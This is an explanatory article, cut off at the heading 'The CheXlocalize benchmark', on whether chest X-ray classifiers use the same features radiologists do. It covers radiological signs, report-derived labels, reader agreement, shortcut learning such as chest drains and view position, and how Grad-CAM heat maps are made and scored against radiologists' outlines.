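# Chest X-ray classifiers and clinician trust: do model explanations match the features radiologists use?

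## What do radiologists look for, and what does a classifier compute?

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, is a flat picture of the shadows that the ribs, heart, blood vessels and lungs cast when X-rays pass through the body. Air looks dark because it lets the rays through, while bone and fluid look pale because they stop more of them. Radiologists look for findings, which are abnormalities they can report from the image, such as fluid in the lungs or a broken rib. A classifier is a computer model that does part of this job by taking an image and returning a probability for each finding on a fixed list.

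AI software for reading chest X-rays is now in ordinary clinical use. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared over 35 AI devices for chest radiographs by early 2026 (Sharma, Long and colleagues, *CheXthought*, 2026). In the UK, 75% of radiology departments use AI to identify features on scans, including scans of other parts of the body, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census (reported in AuntMinnieEurope, *More work than relief*). The vendor Harrison.ai says its chest X-ray product is in more than 58 NHS trusts and health boards (*From Pilot to National Infrastructure*). In Thailand, a system from Siriraj Hospital and the company Perceptra screens films and moves abnormal ones up the queue in about 610 hospitals (Posttoday, *ศิริราชดัน AI อ่านเอกซเรย์ ขยายใช้แล้ว 610 โรงพยาบาลทั่วไทย*, 2026).

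A doctor who gets a probability from one of these systems may reasonably want to know how the system reached it, and many systems offer some kind of explanation. Whether the explanation matches a radiologist's depends on which features radiologists point to, and that is less settled than one might expect.

### The signs on the film

Pulmonary oedema usually spreads through both lungs, while a fracture may take up a few millimetres of one rib.

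Oedema is fluid that has leaked from the blood vessels into the lung, most often because a failing heart lets pressure build up in the lung veins. Early on, blood diverts to the upper lobes and the vessels there look fuller. When pressure in the lung veins reaches roughly 25 to 30 mmHg, fluid collects in the interstitium, the thin tissue around the air sacs. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part II)* (Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues, 2009) reports that the large vessels then lose their sharp edges, the airway walls look thicker, and fine white septal lines appear. The best known of these lines, Kerley B lines, are about 2 centimetres long and sit at the lower outer edge of the lung. Above 30 mmHg, the fluid generally reaches the air sacs, and a haze fans out from the hila (the roots of the lungs, where the vessels enter) in a pattern radiologists call bat-wing. An enlarged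 heart and fluid around the lungs often accompany oedema.

No single sign settles the diagnosis of pulmonary oedema. *Diagnosing Lung Abnormalities Related to Heart Failure* reports that Kerley B lines have a specificity of 95.8% and a sensitivity of 23.4%, so they rarely appear in people without interstitial oedema, but are also absent in about three-quarters of those who have it. Khan and colleagues warn that heart size and upper-lobe diversion are both hard to judge on a supine film, which radiographers take when a patient cannot stand. Oedema can also be asymmetrical. *Pulmonary edema* (Dias, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how sudden failure of the mitral valve can send fluid mainly into the right upper lobe.

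A fracture shows as a break in the cortex, the dense white outline of the bone. The outline has a step or a gap if the broken ends have shifted, but otherwise the fracture may be almost invisible. Radiologists who outlined fractures for *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Model for Detecting Rib Fractures* included displaced breaks, non-displaced breaks, and healing breaks with callus, a lump of new bone. They checked the films against CT scans and other views. That check matters because standard chest films may miss up to 50–60% of rib fractures, according to *Musculoskeletal ultrasound in traumatic emergencies*. In *Oblique Axis Rib Stretch and Curved Planar Reformats*, a study of CT reconstructions, all the rib fractures that radiologists missed were non-displaced.

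A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. Its main sign is a thin white line, the edge of the lung, with a dark space beyond it that contains no lung markings. *Spontaneous Pneumothorax* adds that when the patient is lying face up, an unusually deep angle at the base of the lung may be the only sign. A fold of skin can produce a similar line, but *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* points out that a skin fold continues outside the chest. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. In a standing patient, the fluid sinks and blunts the sharp angle between the ribs and the diaphragm. In a patient lying flat, it spreads out behind the lung, and the film shows only a faint haze through which the vessels remain visible. *Comparative Interpretation of CT and Standard Radiography of the Pleura* calls this haze difficult to detect, particularly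 when it is on both sides.

### History and earlier films

Much of the information a radiologist uses comes from outside the film. Pneumonia, oedema and collapsed lung can cause the same pale patches in the same regions, and Khan and colleagues hold that in intensive care nobody can diagnose pneumonia from the film without clinical data. Dias and colleagues make a similar point about oedema after a near-drowning, a seizure or a climb above 3,000 metres, where diagnosis depends heavily on the patient's history.

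Radiologists also use earlier films. *Geriatric Chest Imaging* recommends comparison with existing images when long-standing scarring complicates the diagnosis of early heart failure in older patients. In the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 95.8% of the radiologists said they compare with previous imaging whenever they have it. The survey relied on self-report at one hospital, but the practice is standard.

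It is less clear how much the history improves accuracy. Among the experiments collected in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, one from 1986 found that readers of chest films were significantly more accurate when they had a tentative diagnosis than when they had only age and sex. In another, from 1990, the same readers read the same films with and without the history, and there was no significant difference except an extra 6.5 seconds per case.

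### How a classifier learns

Most chest X-ray classifiers are based on a method that doesn't require radiologists to mark images. For *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) collected 224,316 films of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital, along with the reports radiologists had written during routine work. A rule-based program searched the summary section of each report for 14 labels: no finding, enlarged cardiomediastinum, cardiomegaly (a large heart), lung lesion, lung opacity, oedema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis (collapsed lung), pneumothorax, pleural effusion, other pleural abnormality, fracture and support devices. It classified each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, "No evidence of pulmonary edema" counts as negative, and a pattern that "may represent" oedema counts as uncertain.

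The program did this well. Compared with two radiologists' labels for 1,000 reports, it scored 0.993 for spotting mentions of oedema and 0.975 for fracture, where 1 is perfect. But these scores measure only how accurately the program read the reports. In the paper's worked example, the phrase "old right rib fractures" produces a positive fracture label, as a fresh break would. The positive, uncertain and negative training labels add up to every study in the set, so a film seems to have counted as having no fracture if its report never mentioned the ribs, and the same would apply if the radiologist missed a fracture. Of the training studies, 26% had a positive label for oedema and under 4% had one for fracture.

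The model is a convolutional network. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its own numbers and adds up the products. The sum is high where a particular local pattern occurs, such as an edge or a patch of texture. Each subsequent layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's output, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A final step weights these responses and combines them into one number between 0 and 1 for each finding.

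Irvin and colleagues used a DenseNet121 network and shrank every image to 320 by 320 pixels. A chest film covers about 35 to 43 centimetres, so each pixel represents more than a millimetre of the patient. *Non‐glandular findings on breast ultrasound. Part II*, which covers ultrasound rather than X-ray, grades a rib displacement under 1 millimetre as mild, and a displacement that small would be lost within a single pixel. Bat-wing haze remains easily visible at this resolution.

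Training consists of adjusting the filters to reduce a quantity called the loss. In the simplest version, the loss for one image is

$$L = -\sum_{o\,:\,y_o \neq u}\left[\,y_o \log p_o + (1-y_o)\log(1-p_o)\,\right]$$

Here *o* runs over the 14 labels, *y* is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, *p* is the model's probability, and the sum skips uncertain labels (*u*). For a film with a positive oedema label, an output of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and an output of 0.1 adds 2.3. After each batch of 16 images, the training algorithm adjusts the filters to reduce the total loss. For oedema, the final model instead treated uncertain labels as positive because that version scored best on a separate set of 200 studies. The team guessed that it did so because a radiologist who writes "possible mild pulmonary edema" generally thinks it is there.

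That formula contains only labels and probabilities, with no term for a septal line or a cortical step. The classifier can therefore learn any pixel pattern that lowers the loss, including a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease.

AUROC, the usual measure of success, has the same gap. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order in which the model ranks the films, so two models that produce the same ranking for different reasons get the same score. On 500 test studies, with the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference, the CheXpert model reached 0.97 for effusion, at least 0.9 for oedema and 0.85 for atelectasis. On oedema it did better than each of three other radiologists, but not better than their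 majority vote. The test covered five findings, and fracture was not one of them. Neither the model nor the radiologists had the history or earlier films, which are part of the evidence described above.

The recipe has lasted. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) still starts from CheXpert's report-derived labels.

### How far radiologists agree

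Training classifiers on the signs radiologists use might fix this, but the result would depend on which radiologists supplied the signs. The largest body of evidence on this is the CheXthought dataset, which Sharma and colleagues released in April 2026. They had 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries read 50,312 films from the CheXpert collection. Readers explained their reasoning aloud while dragging a cursor over the regions they were discussing. The dataset contains 103,592 of these step-by-step explanations, called chains of thought.

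The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Alongside kappa, the table gives the share of readings that mentioned a finding when the original hospital report listed it as present.

| Finding | Agreement between readers (kappa) | Readings that matched a positive report |
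|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 | 55.4% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 82.5% |
| Oedema | 0.71 | 64.5% |
| Fracture | 0.70 | 46.8% |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 37.4% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vaguely defined labels, and the agreement figures are consistent with this. Agreement on fracture, which is rare but looks distinctive, is about as high as on oedema. Agreement is poor on pneumonia, a clinical diagnosis that the film can only suggest. Agreement improves somewhat with experience, with kappa rising from 0.68 among second-year residents to 0.79 among fully qualified staff.

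These values are best treated as rough, because they come from 47,297 readings of 22,712 films, so most rest on two readers per film. Readers could also open the original report after about two minutes, and the median reading took 5.3 minutes, so seeing the report may have made their answers more alike. Even with access to the report, readers left out the fracture more than half the time, as the right-hand column shows. Some of those fractures were probably old, healed breaks that nobody thought worth mentioning, but classifiers get their labels from the hospital reports.

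Moreover, kappa compares only verdicts, so two readers who both call oedema count as agreeing perfectly even if one relied on septal lines and the other on haze around the hila. To compare the regions the readers marked, the team used intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. IoU averaged 0.60 between pairs of readers. This matters when a model's explanation is scored against one radiologist's markings, because another radiologist would not have scored 1 either.

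Readers also searched differently. They most often began near the centre of the upper chest, around the windpipe and the top of the right hilum, and reached the outer edges of the lungs only 40–48% of the way through their markings. They marked support devices within the first four points in 65% of cases, pneumothorax in 45%, and oedema in only 4–5%. About a third searched broadly, covering an average of 11.7 of 16 zones, a third kept to the central column, and a third searched narrowly, covering 6.4 zones. The broad searchers matched the hospital report more often than the narrow ones (78.2% against 68.3%), although the statistical effect was small.

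Readers also varied in whether they used the clinical history. When the report included one, they referred to it 54.9% of the time. Among films where one reader used the history and another did not, the reader who used it agreed more closely with the report in 29.4% of cases and less closely in 26.7%.

It is unclear how much of this is attention in the ordinary sense. Sharma and colleagues state that cursor tracing is not eye gaze. It records what a reader chose to mark while speaking and misses the rapid, mostly unconscious glances that eye trackers pick up. The instructions may also have shaped the order, since they placed lines, tubes and devices right after image quality and before any other observation. The early attention to devices could therefore be due as much to the form as to how conspicuous a tube looks. Eye tracking avoids that problem but has been done on a smaller scale. Of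 the two earlier eye-tracking datasets that the team cites, one has five radiologists and the other has one.

### Plausible, faithful and correct

Most explanations of a model's output are either heat maps or written explanations. A heat map, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image influenced the output. Written explanations can come from a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text. Either kind can succeed in one respect and fail in another, as a single film from the CheXpert paper shows.

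The patient had hazy markings in the middle and lower parts of both lungs and an enlarged heart, most consistent with oedema from heart failure. Two radiologists had misread the film, but the model gave oedema a probability of 0.824. In the team's judgement, the heat map also put the oedema in the right place. This makes the map plausible, meaning that it convinces a person. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and the film alone cannot establish it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the probability stayed at 0.82 when someone blacked out both lungs but fell sharply when they erased a "portable" marker in the corner. The map would still look convincing, but it would be unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the marker, which no radiologist would accept as a reason to diagnose oedema.

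A vision-language model might describe the same film as "hazy markings in both lungs, enlarged heart". Both statements are true of the image, so the explanation is correct, whatever actually produced the model's answer. If the model wrote "normal heart size" instead, the explanation would be incorrect even if the diagnosis of oedema was right. Comparing explanations with radiologists' features provides good evidence about plausibility and correctness, but much less about faithfulness, which has to be tested with experiments on the model.

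Doctors' trust in a classifier also needs to be distinguished from their reliance on it. Trust is the belief that the system is dependable, while reliance is following its advice in the report. A doctor can rely on a system without trusting it. For example, a tired registrar who thinks little of the software may accept its reading because disagreeing would take longer. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, is one cause of overreliance. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure overreliance they have to give doctors some wrong advice and see what they report.

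## How can a classifier be right for the wrong reason?

The chest drain is the easiest shortcut to understand. Doctors insert this tube between the ribs to let out the air of a pneumothorax, and it shows up on the X-ray as a bright line. A drain is a good clue that the patient has a pneumothorax, but it is no use for diagnosis because the doctor who inserted it already knew about the pneumothorax.

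Suppose a hospital has 1,000 films, divided as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No pneumothorax | 20 | 880 | 900 |

A program that detects only chest drains would flag 100 films, 80 of them correctly. It would have a sensitivity for pneumothorax of 80%, a specificity of 97.8% (880 of 900) and a respectable AUROC of 0.89. But it would miss all 20 patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who need the diagnosis most.

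Relying on drains lowers the training loss. A classifier that gave every film a probability of 0.1, the overall rate of pneumothorax, would have an average loss of about 0.33 under the formula given earlier. If it instead gave 0.8 to films with a drain and 0.02 to the rest, the loss would fall to about 0.15. Training therefore adjusts the filters to detect drains. It also adjusts them to detect the edge of the collapsed lung, since the 20 untreated cases still add a lot to the loss, and a real classifier may learn a mixture of the two. But a drain is much easier to find than the lung edge, which is a thin, faint line.

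Testing the classifier on held-out films from the same collection would not reveal the problem. A test set of 200 films would contain about 16 treated and 4 untreated cases, and the drain detector would again score 80% and 97.8%. The same doctors treated the patients in the training and test sets, so the drain predicts the label equally well in both. In an emergency department, where nobody has a drain yet, the detector's sensitivity would fall to zero.

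### Drains in real data

The real figures are close to the invented ones. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one.

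The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases treated with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. A model that detected only drains would score about 0.5 on the cases without a drain, so this model had learned something about pneumothorax itself, though much less than a reader would infer from the overall AUROC.

The size of the pneumothorax may also explain the gap. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax undrained, and small ones are harder to see, so even a model that ignored drains might do worse on untreated cases. However, size is unlikely to be the full explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that classifiers gave higher pneumothorax scores to films with drains even when there was no pneumothorax.

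Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this kind of problem hidden stratification, meaning that a label covers several groups of patients and a good average hides a bad result in one of them. A bad result in one group is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it can have other causes. In the same paper, a model for hip fractures had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures, probably because subtle fractures are rare and hard to see.

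### Recognising the hospital

Some shortcuts are spread across the whole film. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 films from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of films from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from those two sources, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana.

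The 0.931 on the pooled films is strange, because the same model scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. The pooled score was higher because AUROC compares positive films with negative ones, and about 91% of the pooled positives came from Mount Sinai while 80% of the negatives came from the NIH. Most comparisons were therefore between films from different hospitals, and a model could rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. When the team ranked films only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUROC was 0.861.

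A network trained to recognise which hospital a film came from was right for more than 99.9% of films from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal markers that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, but it could identify the hospital without them. When the team divided NIH films into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the markers would have left most of the identifying information in place.

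The team also ran an experiment that isolates the cause. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on films from the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut made the model score much higher on the test developers usually run, and seems to have made it worse elsewhere. The drop in Indiana is less certain than the rise at the training hospitals, since only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia.

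Early COVID-19 classifiers were an extreme case. Many developers took their positive films from one source and their negative films from another, so any feature that identified a film's source also identified its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a classifier of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using negative films from the NIH and positive films from an online repository of 408 images, many of them cropped from scientific papers. The AUROC was 0.992 on new films from these sources but 0.76 on films from Spain, a loss of about half of the model's performance above chance.

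DeGrave and colleagues then edited films to find out which cues mattered. In one pair, moving the left–right marker from a COVID-positive film to a negative one raised the model's probability of COVID-19 for the negative film from about one in a million to about one half. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The reverse swap lowered the positive film's probability only to about 99%, so the marker was one cue among several. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative film also raised its probability, because patients in the two sources tended to be positioned differently.

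Careful data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast predicted the COVID label in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. However, careful collection isn't always enough. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on positive and negative films from the same region of Spain, and the AUROC still fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on films from other sources.

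### Fractures and the path to the scanner

The best-known evidence on fractures comes from hips rather than ribs. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays, and it detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The same image features could predict which scanner model had taken the X-ray (AUROC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Hospital variables of this kind predicted fractures better without any image (0.89) than the image did.

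To see how much of the 0.78 came from such variables, the team paired each fracture film with a similar film that showed no fracture. If the two patients have the same age and symptoms and were X-rayed on the same scanner, the model can't use those variables to tell their films apart.

| Fracture films compared with | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random films without a fracture | 0.77 |
| Films matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
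| Films also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Films also matched on scanner and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. It had apparently learned which patients tend to get hip fractures and how the hospital handles those patients, but almost nothing about the fractures themselves.

That result doesn't apply to every fracture model. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip fracture model from Adelaide, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 after matching. This was an easier test because they had fewer variables to match on, but a score that high makes a large hidden dependence on those variables unlikely. The way the models were built may also matter. The model that failed used a network trained on everyday photographs, with a simple classifier fitted to its output, so its filters had never adapted to fractures.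 Zech and colleagues suspected that image size has a similar effect, because a model is more likely to rely on other features if shrinking a film destroys the real sign. Rib fractures are small enough for this to be a concern.

### Newer models

These cases date from 2018 to 2020, but there is no strong reason to expect that larger models and datasets have since solved the problem. Many recent classifiers consist of a small classification layer trained on top of a foundation model, which is a large network pre-trained on a broad collection of images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) points out that if the foundation model's features include the drain, and the drain predicts the label, nothing prevents the added layer from relying on it. More data of the same kind contains the same correlation, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns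 that adding data doesn't necessarily help.

The recent evidence on drains is mixed. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite earlier tests in which six models trained on paired images and text all did better on films with drains. They also trained simple classifiers on features from the frozen image network of one of these models, MedCLIP. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than the older model's 0.94 and 0.77.

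The small gap is weak evidence for or against progress because the drain labels are poor. For films without pneumothorax, the labels came from another network, which marked nearly half of them as having a drain, a share that looks implausibly high. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five films by eye, three had drains that the labels had missed.

A classifier can also use one finding as a shortcut to another. Because effusions often accompany oedema, a model could raise its oedema score when an effusion is present, without detecting any fluid in the lung itself. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits real films to test for such shortcuts, and its results indicate that state-of-the-art models may be taking them. Radiologists also treat an effusion as supporting evidence for oedema, so this shortcut is less clearly wrong than others, but it becomes a problem when the model treats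 an effusion as sufficient evidence.

### View position and oedema

The clearest recent result concerns the direction of the X-ray beam. For a standard film, the patient stands with their chest against the detector and the beam enters through the back (a posteroanterior, or PA, view). If the patient is too ill to stand, a technician usually brings a portable machine to the bed and the beam enters from the front (an anteroposterior, or AP, view).

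Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, trained a classifier for 14 findings on the NIH films (67,310 PA and 44,810 AP). The classifier uses DINOv3, a foundation model trained on ordinary photographs. Its average AUROC was 0.813, fairly close to the best published results on the same films, and that score gives no sign of a problem.

The team then tested whether the scores depended on the view. Suppose oedema is more common on AP films. In the easy comparison, the films with oedema are all AP and the films without it are all PA, so a model that rates oedema as more likely on AP films does better. In the hard comparison, the views are swapped, so the same model does worse. A classifier that didn't use the view should do about equally well on both. Across the findings, this classifier scored 0.881 on the easy comparison and 0.656 on the hard one.

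The gap of 0.225 (95% confidence interval 0.210 to 0.242) is more than four times the threshold of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues set in advance. The result for film rotation, which they tested in the same way, was 0.046, just below the threshold.

The 0.225 probably overstates the effect of the view. Patients who can stand for a PA film are likely to have milder oedema, and patients in bed are likely to have another lung problem. The hard comparison would therefore be harder even for a radiologist who ignored the view. A cleaner test would compare different views of the same patient in the same condition.

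*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind for pleural effusion. The team trained classifiers on data with ten levels of correlation between view and effusion, then used an image generator to redraw each test film in the opposite view. As the correlation increased, AUROC on the redrawn films fell towards chance, while AUROC on the original films declined more slowly. This shows that classifiers will use the view when it is informative enough. Because the team set the correlations deliberately, the test does not show how heavily a typical hospital model relies on the view.

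There is good reason to expect the view to matter for oedema in particular, although *DDxBasis* reports the gap only as an average over findings. People with severe heart failure are often too breathless to stand, so they get a portable film. The data collected by Zech and colleagues fit this pattern. At Mount Sinai, where about 80% of the films with a recorded type were portable, 16.9% of all films had an oedema label, compared with 1.2% in Indiana, where every patient was an outpatient. Some of this fourteen-fold difference comes from labelling, since the Mount Sinai labels counted findings that a radiologist had raised only as a possibility, but labelling probably doesn't explain all of it.

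An AP film can also look like oedema, because the view makes the heart look bigger and, if the patient is lying flat, the vessels in the upper lobes look fuller. A radiologist knows how the technician took the film and can allow for this. A classifier trained only on images and labels has to infer the view from the image, and training rewards it for using the view as evidence rather than correcting for it. The view changes the appearance of the whole chest, so a heat map over the heart and lungs might look sensible even when the classifier is relying on the view.

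The likely errors resemble those of the drain detector. The classifier would give too high an oedema score to a patient in bed with clear lungs, and too low a score to a patient who walked into a clinic with early oedema, for whom the software could have been most useful.

Testing at another hospital may not expose this shortcut, because other hospitals also use portable machines for their sickest patients. DeGrave and colleagues raised this concern in 2020, after finding that networks could identify the view and the patient's sex on films from outside hospitals too. There is some evidence that removing the cue helps. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports that a pneumonia model did better at outside hospitals after its developers trained it to ignore the view.

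### Signals that people cannot see

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found a signal that radiologists can't see, unlike a drain or a portable film, which they can see once somebody points it out. The team trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest films, and for Black patients the AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99. It was still at least 0.96 on films from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The obvious explanations, body mass index and disease labels, could not account for these results, because they predicted race with AUROCs of at most 0.55 and 0.61 respectively.

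In the more worrying experiment, the team trained a network only to detect disease, then froze its filters and trained a new final layer to predict race. The new layer reached an AUROC of 0.86, so the features learned for detecting disease also contained a good deal of information about race.

This doesn't show that the disease model used the information, because its original final layer could have given those features no weight. Showing that it did would take a further test, such as the matched comparisons for hip fracture. But Banerjee and colleagues are right that radiologists would struggle to notice if a model misread films because the patient was Black, since nothing visible on the film would reveal the reason for the error.

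A signal that radiologists can't see may still be valid evidence of disease. Fluid in the lung, for example, might slightly alter the texture of a film before any septal line becomes visible. A classifier that detected this change would be using evidence of oedema, even if no radiologist could confirm it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines a shortcut as a cue with no causal relation to the task, so an unfamiliar cue like this one wouldn't count.

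The faint texture would be present whether the patient was in a clinic or in intensive care, and it would disappear as the fluid cleared. By contrast, a drain depends on whether a doctor has already treated the patient, and a scanner's signature depends on what the hospital bought. One way to check whether a classifier relies on a valid signal is to test whether it still detects the disease when the usual cue is absent, as in untreated pneumothorax or oedema on a PA film.

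Age is a borderline case. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, DeGrave describes a system that detects that a patient is elderly and predicts a higher chance of COVID-19. He says this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but that it is unexpected and not transparent. Age can be a real risk factor, and it may remain one at the next hospital. But the doctor also knows the patient's age. If the classifier has already raised its probability because the patient is 85, and the doctor raises it again for the same reason, age is counted twice.

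Badgeley and colleagues estimated how much this double counting worsens the detection of hip fractures. They combined the image model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent, which is roughly what a doctor who can't see inside the model has to do. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the details together. The average loss is small, but AUROC measures only how well patients are ranked, so double counting could still leave a doctor far too confident about an individual patient.

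## Do heat maps mark the places radiologists mark?

If a classifier has detected a chest drain rather than a pneumothorax, an accurate heat map would highlight the drain, and a radiologist could then discount the result. This is the main argument for showing heat maps beside the probabilities. Saporta, Gui and colleagues noted in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) that many of the large vendors of chest X-ray software display some marking of this kind. The simplest way to check the maps is to have radiologists outline each finding and then measure how well the map matches the outline.

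### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

The usual way to make these heat maps is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). It starts from the network's last set of feature maps, the grids of numbers that the filters produce. DenseNet121 has 1,024 maps in this set.

For each cell, the software calculates a gradient, which is the rate at which the finding's score rises as the number in that cell rises. It averages the gradients over the whole feature map and uses the average as that map's weight. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

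$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Here *y* is the score for the finding before the network converts it to a probability, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, *N* is the number of cells in the grid, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight. Suppose there are only two feature maps, whose weights for oedema are 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with the values 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with the values 0 and 5 gets −1, which becomes 0. The last step is to enlarge the grid *M* to the size of the film and colour it, typically red for high values and blue for low ones.

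The method discards negative totals, so the map shows only evidence for a finding. A sharp, clear angle at the base of the lung counts against an effusion, but it would not be highlighted on an effusion map.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out that for a network like DenseNet121, the cell totals, before the negative ones are set to zero, add up to the finding's score minus a constant. The map spreads that score over the film, so it can't serve as an independent check on whether the score is right.

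The colours can also mislead. If the software scales them to each map's own range, even a film with a 1% probability of fracture gets a red spot somewhere. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), a model for bone and joint X-rays, avoids this by making the overlay fainter as the fracture probability falls and hiding it below 50%.

### Why the grid is too coarse for a rib fracture

DenseNet121 shrinks the image 32-fold in each direction to produce its last feature maps. An image 224 pixels across becomes a 7 by 7 grid, and one 320 pixels across becomes a 10 by 10 grid. On a film of 35 by 43 centimetres, each cell of the 7 by 7 grid covers about 5 by 6 centimetres, enough for roughly two ribs and the space between them.

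Suppose a radiologist draws a 1 by 2 centimetre outline around a rib fracture, and the map highlights only the correct cell. The outline covers 2 square centimetres and the cell covers about 30, so more than nine-tenths of the highlighted area is not fracture. Enlarging the grid blends neighbouring cells into a smooth blob that looks more detailed than it is, but it can't recover where in the cell the break lies. This is much less of a problem for oedema, because its haze fills many cells.

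*Poly-CAM* (2022) illustrates the problem using a bone X-ray from outside the chest. The ordinary activation map seemed to include a bone fragment and one of the breaks in the cortex, but extended far beyond them. A higher-resolution method that also uses earlier layers of the network picked out smaller structures and appeared to find the fragment and the cortical breaks. This single example shows that sharper maps are possible but gives little evidence of how often they are right.

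### Scoring a match

Intersection over union (IoU), one of the two scores researchers mostly use, divides the area that both the radiologist and the heat map mark by the total area they cover together. Suppose a radiologist marks 20 cells of a grid as oedema and the heat map highlights 40, including 15 of those 20. Together they cover 20 + 40 − 15 = 45 cells, so the IoU is 15/45, or 0.33. Even if the map's 40 cells had included all 20 of the radiologist's, the IoU would have been only 20/40, or 0.5, because the map is twice the size of the radiologist's outline.

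The hit rate, also called the pointing game, is the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the area the radiologist marked. The map in this example scores a hit if its brightest point is in one of the 15 shared cells, despite its mediocre IoU, and a miss if that point is in one of the other 25 highlighted cells.

Each score has a weakness that matters for these findings. If both lungs have oedema, a map with a single bright spot in the right lung would score a hit without showing that the disease is on both sides. For a fracture, the brightest point can miss a small outline by 2 or 3 centimetres even when the brightest cell is the right one, because the point usually lies near the middle of that cell.

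IoU also depends on the threshold for how bright a cell must be to count as highlighted. Saporta and colleagues used Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold that best separates a map's bright pixels from its dark ones. Tuning the threshold for each finding instead made no significant difference to how the maps compared with radiologists.

### The CheXlocalize benchmark

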